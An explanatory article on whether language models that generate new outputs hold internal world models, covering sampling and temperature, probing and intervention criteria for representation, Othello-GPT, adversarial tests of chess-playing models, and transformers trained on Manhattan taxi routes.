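# Generating new facts consistent with a learned model: sampling from a distribution and having an internal representation

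## What sampling, representing and checking mean here

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT and similar systems write by choosing a word based on those probabilities, adding it to the text, and computing again. This procedure does not limit them to sentences from their training data. They produce new chess games, directions across a city, statements about people, and proofs, and some of these are correct.

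How far anyone can trust the results depends partly on how often a plausible continuation is also correct. It also depends on a separate question, easily confused with the first, of whether the network contains anything that represents the chess position, city or family under discussion, so that a wrong continuation would conflict with it. Here, an internal representation is a pattern inside the model that carries information about a state or fact and helps produce the output. A world model is a larger structure, made up of states and rules for moving between them, that accounts for the data. In chess, a state is a board position, and the rules determine which positions can follow it.

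### From text to probabilities, and back to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list. The numbers produced along the way are the model's activations. The model predicts the next token using only the final layer's numbers for the last token, so any information that affects the prediction must be carried into those numbers. After "New Orleans is in", a good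 model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the model the opening of a passage and adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pre-training includes no check of whether a sentence is true. In fine-tuning, people rate alternative answers, and developers train the model towards the higher-rated ones.

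A list of probabilities is not yet text, because a program still has to pick a token. Suppose the next token must be a name, and the model assigns 0.60 to "Ana", 0.20 to "Ben", 0.15 to "Dora" and 0.05 to "Eve". Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so "Ana" comes out every time. Random sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities, so "Ana" comes out in about 60 runs out of 100 and "Ben" in about 20. Users can often tilt the draw with a setting, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the raw score that the model computes for token i, then

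pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Setting T = 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises "Ana" to 0.85. At T = 2 it falls to 0.42. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one bad draw can lead to errors in everything after it. Even if errors didn't spread this way, and each token in a 100-token answer had an independent 0.99 chance of being acceptable, the whole answer would be free of error only about 37% of the time. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but when that token is wrong, the same error occurs on every run.

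Sampling turns the model's probabilities into text, but it doesn't explain how those probabilities arose. A network trained only to predict sequences might come to represent facts if representing them improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein make this argument in reply to the common objection that a system which only predicts sequences cannot really know anything. They say the objection wrongly infers how a system works from what it is trained to do. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, not true belief, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Experiments are needed to find out whether any particular network represents facts.

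### New facts and what they must agree with

"New" means here that a statement was absent from the training data, and that covers three rather different achievements:

- An unseen valid string, such as a legal sequence of chess moves that nobody has played. It has to obey the rules and nothing more.
- An unstated consequence of learned facts. One document gives a woman's son, another gives the son's daughter, and no document names the grandmother.
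- A truth nobody knew, such as a theorem without an earlier proof.

The categories overlap. A new theorem is also an unstated consequence, because it follows from axioms that mathematicians have had for a long time. The difference is that nobody has an existing answer to check it against.

Consistency is just as ambiguous, because an output can agree with the rule behind the data, with the model's other outputs, or with the world, and agreement with one guarantees little about the others. A legal chess game follows the rules without describing anything that happened. A correct deduction from a faulty family record agrees with the record but can be false. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, and it correctly answered "yes". It also answered "yes" when he asked about April 7. The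 Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun only about once a month, so the two answers can't both be true. A person could have spotted the conflict without knowing which date was right. Plausible outputs that are false or invalid, like the second "yes", are called hallucinations.

### Three routes to one answer

Suppose a model learns from one document that Ana is Ben's mother and from another that Ben is Carla's father. When asked for Carla's grandmother, it gives "Ana" a probability of 0.60. Some of the remaining 0.40 may be correctly assigned, since Carla has another grandmother whom neither fact names. At least three mechanisms could have produced the 0.60.

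The model might work by word association. "Ana" occurs near "Ben" and "mother", "Ben" occurs near "Carla", and "grandmother" resembles "mother", so the model ranks "Ana" highest without representing who descends from whom. Or it might reproduce a sentence from its training data, such as "Carla visited her grandmother Ana", in which case the answer is not a new fact. Or it might combine the two parent links into a family tree and read off the grandmother.

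The correct answer is the same in all three cases, but other questions can distinguish the mechanisms. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "Ana" when someone asks for Carla's grandmother, for her aunt, and for her grandmother after adding that the records were wrong and Ben's mother is Dora.

| Mechanism | Grandmother | Aunt | Grandmother, after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
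| Word association | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Memorised sentence | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Composed family tree | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With greedy decoding, every model that gives "Ana" a probability of 0.60 would answer the original question correctly every time. With random sampling at temperature 1, even the model with the family tree would fail to say "Ana" in about 40 runs out of 100. So neither a high score nor a wrong answer settles whether a model has an internal representation.

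Philosophers have long considered memorisation as a rival explanation of clever behaviour. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called "Blockhead", that stores an answer to every question a judge could ask it. Its conversation would match an adult's, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, the explanation that evidence has to rule out. They think the evidence does rule it out, because models also combine learned patterns into new outputs, but they grant that models can repeat long stretches of their training text. Because models can do this, researchers worry about data contamination, where the training data already contain the test question.

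### The GPT-3 nonsense exchange

A 2022 argument over GPT-3 concerned this difficulty. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in *The Economist*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter took GPT-3's serious answers to nonsensical questions as a sign that it lacked understanding. A LessWrong user, identified by Davis as "rictic", replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Rictic found that GPT-3 could often tell nonsensical questions from sensible ones if the prompt instructed it to answer nonsense with "yo be real".

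One commenter tried the prompt and asked a sensible question, who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real". GPT-3 also gave confident answers that the evidence didn't seem to support, such as "yes" when asked whether Erasmus Darwin ever visited the Channel Islands. The commenter was not convinced that GPT-3 had a model of the world, and thought it just as likely that it was doing a very sophisticated database lookup.

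A second commenter attributed much of the trouble to poor sampling and concluded that the model had the capability. At temperature 0.7, repeated runs of the great-grandparents question gave "yo be real", "Amos and Abigail Harding", and the names of the president's parents. The commenter then switched to a setting that generates twenty completions and keeps the one with the highest probability. With that setting, several of the confident answers changed to "There is no record of" followed by the subject of the question.

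The second commenter had a point. The network's parameters were identical in every run, so the first transcript was weak evidence that a world model was missing. But the better transcript did not show that there was one. When asked how many chromosomes a ginkgo tree has per cell, GPT-3's answer was 40 in both transcripts, and the second commenter counted this as correct. The first commenter then cited a genome database that lists twelve pairs, or 24 chromosomes, so the more careful search had returned the same false answer.

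Another participant objected to the prompt. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model might start with a probability of perhaps 1 in 10,000 that any given question is nonsense. The prompt's warning about nonsense might raise that to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% from 1 in 3 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, compared with about 40,000 when starting from 1 in 10,000. Superficial cues, such as words from distant subjects in one sentence, might provide a ratio of 8 but are unlikely to provide one of 40,000. The starting figures are guesses, but the argument is good and applies whenever a prompt mentions what the model is supposed to detect.

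Davis suspected that GPT-3 was sorting questions by how unusual they were rather than by whether they made sense. When he allowed "I don't know" as a third answer, GPT-3 gave it even for easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the questions it did answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged the sorting better than chance, though on a very small sample, and "certainly not reliable". A later commenter in the thread reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt. The disagreement about why GPT-3 had failed could still have continued indefinitely, because everyone involved was arguing from the models' outputs.

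### What counts as a representation

Researchers can also look at the activations. The philosophical tradition behind this starts from the idea of carrying information, as smoke does about fire and thermometers do about temperature (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). But carrying information is not enough for representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

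To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the activations. They label a set of inputs with the property, train the probe to predict the labels, and score it on inputs that it has not met. The score has an exact meaning. If Z is the property and h the activations, the mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is what remains of it once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss L can never fall below H(Z | h), so I(Z; h) is at least H(Z) − L. Imagine a probe that reads from the activations whether the first person in a sentence is an ancestor or a descendant of the second. If each is true half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the relation.

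*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) derives, under a mild assumption, that a network's activations hold as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the family relation itself from names and verbs that the network had merely passed along, so the probe's success alone doesn't show that the network represents the relation. For this reason, Harding considers only probes that could plausibly stand in for what the later layers do with the activations. She provisionally suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same type should do as well.

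Harding's condition of use calls for an intervention, in which researchers change an activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. Her version reduces the information about one property that any plausible probe can extract, and leaves other information intact. If the model was using the information, its performance should get worse. In one of her examples, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, the two verbs should become about equally probable. Leaving other information intact is hard because the same activation also carries information about the grammar of the whole sentence. An intervention that damages both would lower performance without showing which one mattered. Researchers have applied probes and interventions to Othello-GPT, a network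 that learned a board game from lists of moves, and to the judgements of truth and falsehood that a model may carry.

Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation. Harding thinks it must, because representations should explain failures as well as successes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that only truths can count as information on Fred Dretske's theory, so a theory that equated representing something with carrying the information that it is so would leave no room for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The possibility of error matters in practice whichever side is right. A model that names the wrong grandmother may contain a wrong family tree, or it may contain a right one and have produced an unlucky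 sample, and better sampling can help only in the second case.

Herrmann and Levinstein require more because they are looking for something closer to belief, an internal representation of whether a statement is true. Their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which a model can satisfy to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that the verdicts decoded from the activations be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have learned the answer. Accuracy is not enough by itself, because in any usable set of settled facts the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online, and a probe might detect that property instead. Coherence requires logical consistency, the same verdict for paraphrases, and verdicts for compound statements as well as simple ones. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number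 of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Coherence is not enough by itself either, because "most Westerners believe it" may be about as coherent a property as "it is true". Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds. A model might track the truth in a different way for each subject, but investigators could not then read its verdict on a subject they had not already examined.

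Their use criterion corresponds to Harding's condition, and they admit that it is harder to test for truth than for grammar. Researchers can predict the next verb if they change a noun from plural to singular inside the model, but the effect of changing a true belief to a false one depends on what else affects the output, since honest and deceptive answers both draw on accurate information.

### The four tests

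These conditions yield three tests for a system that generates new facts, and the problem of checking adds a fourth.

- Encoding: the activations represent the state that determines what may validly follow. For Carla's family, a suitable probe can recover that Ana is the mother of Carla's father. This combines Harding's condition of information with Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy.
- Use: the outputs depend on what the activations encode. If researchers replace Ana with Dora as Ben's mother inside the model, the answer about Carla's grandmother changes to "Dora".
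- Coherence: the same content gets the same verdict however the model reaches it and however anyone asks. "Who is Carla's grandmother?" and "Is Carla Ana's granddaughter?" must not receive conflicting answers. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity belongs here too, as agreement across subjects.
- Correction: when something detects a conflict, the assertion changes. A model that has written "Dora" withdraws it on finding that its own family tree contains Ana.

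Neither set of conditions includes correction. Harding's requires only that a representation could be wrong, not that anything detect the error. Herrmann and Levinstein deal with beliefs at a single time and leave open how they should change during a conversation. But checking takes place over time. After a statement appears, a checker compares it with a standard and accepts or rejects it. The checker may be part of the model, a second model or separate software. A network could pass the other three tests and still fail this one if an unlucky draw produced "Dora" and every later sentence built on it. Even a generator with no family tree could pass this test if a program with access to the birth records rejected each wrong name before it reached the reader.

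## Othello and chess: does an encoded board govern the moves?

Board games make the four tests easier to run, because a short program can compute the position after any sequence of moves and list every legal next move. Researchers can compare a model's outputs and activations with that position.

The experiment that started this line of work used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game. The written record of a game lists only the squares played, in order.

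Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on such records alone. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves for one version and collected about 140,000 championship games for another.

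On games outside the training data, the move Othello-GPT rated most probable was illegal in 0.01% of positions when it had been trained on random games and in 5.17% when it had been trained on championship games. Before any training, it was illegal in 93.29%. Memorisation can't explain this improvement, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained the network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Othello-GPT therefore produces new facts in the modest sense that it generates valid move sequences it has not seen.

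### Reading a board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not far below the 26.7% that a linear probe achieved on an untrained copy of the network. A nonlinear probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reduced the error to 1.7%, or 9.4% for the championship version.

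This left open the possibility, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The untrained copy is partial evidence against this, since nonlinear probes still had error rates of at least 25.4% on it. But the trained network could have done part of the computation and the probe the rest.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.6% by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player to move and those of the opponent. The old labels worked less well because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, can't express that either-or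 condition.

Even an accuracy of 99.6% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because much of a board can be predicted without working out any captures. Outside the centre, a square that nobody has played on is empty, and the disc placed on the last move still has its owner's colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the "mine" and "yours" probe already classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest point they tested.

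*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe scores with a baseline, which is the accuracy achievable from the move number, who played on a square and how long ago, without simulating any captures. Any accuracy above this baseline has to come from working out captures. The claim that Othello-GPT encodes the board still holds after this comparison, most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" labels. The version trained on random games passes the encoding test.

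### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the encoded board to predict moves. They chose a square in a position and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, leaving the input list of moves unchanged. If the network uses the encoded board, it should then predict the legal moves for the edited position.

For an edited position with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out, so each wrong square counts twice. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about six wrong squares per 100 cases. Li and colleagues also created positions that no legal game can reach, and for these the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.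 This second result is particularly hard to explain by memorised statistics, because no training game could have contained those positions.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect with simple addition:

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the list of activations, p is the direction that the linear probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the push. When they changed the owner of a disc in this way, the average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Othello-GPT passes the use test too.

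The network can also find the legal moves without first working out the full board. Nanda and colleagues checked in which layer the board and the legal moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end, when an empty square is more likely to be legal anyway, so simpler cues may be enough there.

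In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on games from two rule sets, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can produce different boards under the two rule sets. The researchers could edit the network's internal board in one game with a probe trained on the other, almost as well as with the game's own probe. They could also change activations in the middle layers to switch which rules the network applied to a list of moves that fit either game. The networks represented the board in largely the same way for both games and also encoded which game was in progress.

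### Many local rules

A conventional program would keep one board and update it after every move. A transformer can't loop like this. Nanda and colleagues point out that to update a board this way, it would need one layer for each move in the longest game, but Othello-GPT has eight layers and games last up to 60 moves.

In 2024, researchers analyzing the network found that many of its neurons follow separate rules, each covering only a few squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, quote one of these rules, which a single neuron implements: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes mark squares wrongly, and other rules have to outweigh it.

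Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron, with at most four successive tests of the board. In layer 5, which helps turn the board into legal moves, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the rule-like neurons with their trees left the predictions largely intact, while deleting those neurons sharply reduced performance.

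Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time, such as a particular diagonal that makes a square legal. Excluding squares near the centre, this cut the square's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons therefore do what their decision trees describe, but the probability usually did not fall that far, and the researchers accept that they are missing other mechanisms.

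Othello-GPT encodes the states of the game well, but its rules for moving between them seem to be largely a collection of special cases. Such rules can be right almost all the time and still fail in unusual situations, such as a pass, when a player has no legal move and loses the turn. The game record doesn't mark passes. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the model's top prediction is legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass, which makes errors more than twenty times as frequent. A likely reason is that the network relies on players alternating. Nanda and colleagues had found attention mechanisms that pick out every other move, and a pass would disrupt these.

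### Chess models under attack

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) repeated the Othello experiments with 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The larger of two networks made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe on the network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

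Karvonen edited the network's activations to erase a piece it was about to move, then sampled new moves. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the sampled moves were legal on a board without that piece, typically because the network still moved it. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also made the encoded positions of other pieces less distinct, so its imprecision, rather than a failure to use the encoded board, may explain some of the 8% of moves that were still illegal.

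All these results are averages over ordinary or randomly chosen positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, asked whether a chess model ever breaks the rules. They call a generator sound if, for every valid sequence s that has at least one legal continuation,

m(s) ∈ W(s),

where m(s) is the move that the model outputs and W(s) is the set of legal moves after s. One counterexample disproves soundness. Any number of legal games fails to prove it.

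They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million of them). The others contained purposeful play: 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million from Lichess. The objectives were:

- ordinary next-token prediction;
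- prediction of all the legal options at once, with equal probability for each option at each token;
- either of these combined with a board probe, trained together with the network.

In each test, a program played White against the model, which chose its most probable token at each step. The game began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data. White then made only legal moves, and the attack succeeded if the model broke the rules, which included declaring the game over too early. The table shows the results for the network trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games.

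| How White chose among its legal moves | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| The move that the model rated most probable | 17.2% |
| The move that the model rated least probable | 51.6% |
| The move that led to the largest error in the probe's reading of the board | 54.1% |
| A random move | 67.3% |
| The move that gave the highest probability to an illegal reply | 97.2% |

On ordinary test games, 99.86% of this network's moves were legal. If errors were independent, a run of 50 moves would include an illegal one only about 7% of the time. The average is very weak evidence of how the network performs against an opponent that looks for weak spots.

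Illegal moves account for only 44.5 percentage points of the 97.2%. Wrongly predicted game endings account for another 50.2, and the published parts add up to slightly less than the total. A premature ending is a violation, but it is weaker evidence about the board than moving a piece that isn't there.

The same attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against networks trained on 500,000 or 2 million random games. It succeeded only about 39% of the time against the next-token network trained on Lichess games, but the test openings came from that network's training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began with random legal openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, the attack succeeded in 66.7%, 78.5% and 86.4% of cases. These openings were also longer, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a network trained on purposeful games gives most of its probability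 to a few good moves, which keeps play on familiar lines and makes the network appear sound.

Random sampling did not protect against the attack. When the Lichess network sampled from its four most probable tokens at each step, the attack succeeded 65.4% of the time.

Networks trained to predict all the legal options generally withstood the attacks longer, but many of them failed once games passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board that is independent of the length of the game. The cause may simply be that this architecture uses a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never reached the later places. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes places differently, and some of these could make legal moves after move 150. The attacks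 worked on them too, so the basic finding doesn't depend on how the architecture encodes places.

### Does the probed board cause the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the models. One reason is that the attack aimed at the probe had a weak effect on the network's moves. The attack made the probe misread the board, but for the network in the table it caused fewer rule violations than random moves did. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the board the probe reported, and the rest were illegal on that board too.

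Training the probe together with the network didn't help either. With 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, yet the strongest attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the small change to the last layer's activations that would most improve the probe's answer with the one that would most improve the predicted move. The two changes were almost at right angles, which suggests that the two tasks use separate parts of the activations.

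This is good evidence about the last layer, but it doesn't settle what happens earlier. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit an encoded board to see whether the moves changed. All their probes read the last layer, whereas Karvonen's were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their edits in the middle of the network. If the model uses the board in its middle layers, an accurate copy could remain in the last layer without affecting the moves. Probing the last layer would then correctly show that the copy has no effect, even though the model had used the board earlier.

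| | Othello-GPT | Karvonen's chess models | Balogh and Jelasity's chess models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 25 million | 25 and 50 million | 86 million |
| Training games | 20 million random | 16 million human | 500,000 to 16 million, random or purposeful |
| Labels for the linear probe | Mine or yours | Mine or yours | Black or white |
| Layers probed | All | All | Last only |
| Test of the board's role | Edit one square | Erase one piece | Choose moves that make the probe misread the board |
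| Main result | Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 | Legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92% | Fewer violations than random moves in many models |

The training games can't explain the whole disagreement, because Karvonen used the same Lichess collection as Balogh and Jelasity. But their tests differed. Editing the encoded board shows whether the moves usually follow it, while an attack searches for positions where the network breaks the rules, so one network could give both results.

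For the same reason, failure under attack doesn't show that a model has no representation of the board. A network could encode every position correctly, apply the rules correctly in 999 positions out of 1,000, and still lose to an opponent that steers towards the exception. The types of error fit this explanation better than a missing board. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square, or moves its opponent's piece, has the board wrong. But the most common errors in all the models included attempts to move a piece that was blocked or couldn't answer a check, and breaches such as jumping over other pieces. The strongest attack produced more of these rule-related errors than the weaker attacks. Balogh and Jelasity caution that a wrong board could also cause them.

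Still, White could reach a weak spot within an ordinary game from nearly every starting point. Against the network in the table, the strongest attack lasted an average of about 51 moves after the opening. The most plausible explanation is that the network has an imperfect representation of the board, imperfect rules for using it, or both. Editing the encoded board in the middle layers at the positions where an attack succeeds would help to tell these apart. If correcting the board led to a legal move, the representation was at fault. If the network still made the illegal move, even though similar edits worked elsewhere, the fault would lie in how it applied the rules.

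### Coherence and correction

The championship version of Othello-GPT fails the coherence test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work in which the model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The Lichess chess network has a related weakness, since its reliability depends heavily on whether the opening is familiar.

Cao and colleagues also measured the total probability that the random-game version of Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. The most probable move is nearly always legal, but sampling at temperature 1 would produce an illegal move about 7 times in 100 at that stage.

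Linear probes on the activations could separate legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that uses no labelled examples, only how much the activations change from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They do not claim that Othello-GPT uses this information, and the network cannot withdraw a move, so an illegal move becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

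The network does something closer to correction within a single prediction. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in the board encoded at one layer, the next layer partly restored the original, so they repeated the edit in every later layer. This restoration corrects the encoded board before the network outputs a move, but it can't undo a move already in the game record.

In the chess experiments, outside software corrected some of the illegal moves. When the network trained on 10 million random games played both sides unaided, 26.3% of games ended in a violation. This fell to 17.2%, the figure in the table, when a program replaced White's illegal moves with the most probable legal ones. Filtering Black's moves in the same way would reduce the figure to zero, regardless of what the network encodes.

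## Manhattan taxi routes: valid directions without a coherent map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model when most moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. Nobody wins by getting four in a row, and play continues until the board is full.

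Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a generator picks each move by drawing a number from 1 to 7 at random. It keeps no record of the board. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column, from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states with no full column is

(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

Every number is a legal move in all of those states, so this generator would score above 99% on a test of single moves even though it represents nothing. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it gets the legal next tokens exactly right in every state, but getting them almost exactly right guarantees very little.

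### Telling states apart by what can follow

Two boards might differ only in column 3, which holds 996 discs on one and 998 on the other. The remaining columns are nearly empty. Both boards allow two more moves in column 3, but only the first allows a third, so the shortest continuation that separates them is "3, 3, 3".

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalizes this to finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, though it may be long.

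Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode boundary between states q₁ and q₂ as the set of continuations that are valid after q₁ but, after q₂, are valid only until the last token. In one pair of boards they drew, the shortest such continuation has four moves and the longest has 30.

They built two metrics on this idea. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so they count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

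The sequence compression test uses pairs of different openings that lead to the same state. Anything that can follow one opening can follow the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The test samples 30 complete continuations after the first opening and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. A single rejection gives the pair a score of 0. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

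Sequence distinction starts from openings that lead to different states. Let B be the true boundary and Bₘ the boundary implied by the model. Let D be the continuations that are really valid after the first state only, and Dₘ those that the model accepts after the first opening only. Then

recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|,

precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. One metric isn't enough, because the random Connect-4 player treats all openings alike and so has perfect compression but zero distinction recall. Together the metrics are a demanding form of the coherence test that needs only the model's outputs.

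### Learning a city from directions

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, and the median intersection has two exits. Each training sequence contained the origin, the destination, the directions in order ("N", "NW" and so on) and an end marker, but no coordinates. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

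Vafa and colleagues made three training sets:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes, computed after lengthening the streets at random to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that begin at a random intersection and take random turns.

They trained transformers from scratch on each set. The model they analysed for the shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the models for the other sets had 1.5 billion each. Given origins and destinations that had not appeared together in training, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. Of the shortest-path network's routes, 97% were the shortest possible. The valid routes are new facts in the modest sense that they are valid strings that did not appear in training.

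| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable next token is valid | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three networks appear to have learned the city's map when judged by the first two rows, but only the random-walk network seems to come close when judged by the other rows. Even that network treated equivalent openings differently about half the time. Its compression precision was 1.00 when the researchers compared continuations of only one token, so the disagreements appeared only in longer continuations, as in Connect-4.

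### False streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations and fed them to an algorithm that kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets wherever it could. When no real street matched a route's next direction, the algorithm added a false one, choosing the street that kept the route valid the longest.

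The map from the random-walk network contained streets that crossed over others and streets labelled northwest that ran east. Under the strictest limits on the number and length of streets, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

A network with the right map might still occasionally slip when writing out directions. To simulate such slips, the researchers took valid routes and changed a random direction in some of them, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. This makes independent slips an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the network has the right map and loses its place in particular circumstances, which would also produce patterned errors.

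In the detour test, as the network generated a route, the researchers replaced its choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with the legal direction it rated least probable. The destination always remained reachable. This is a cruder attack than the one Balogh and Jelasity used on chess models. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 0.99 to 0.66, and at 10% it fell to 0.06.

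The first drop implies that nearly every route that met a detour failed, because test routes averaged about 39 turns and roughly two-thirds of them would have met no detour. The random-walk network handled detours far better. With detours at half of all turns, 93% of its routes were valid, and with detours at three-quarters of them, 51% were.

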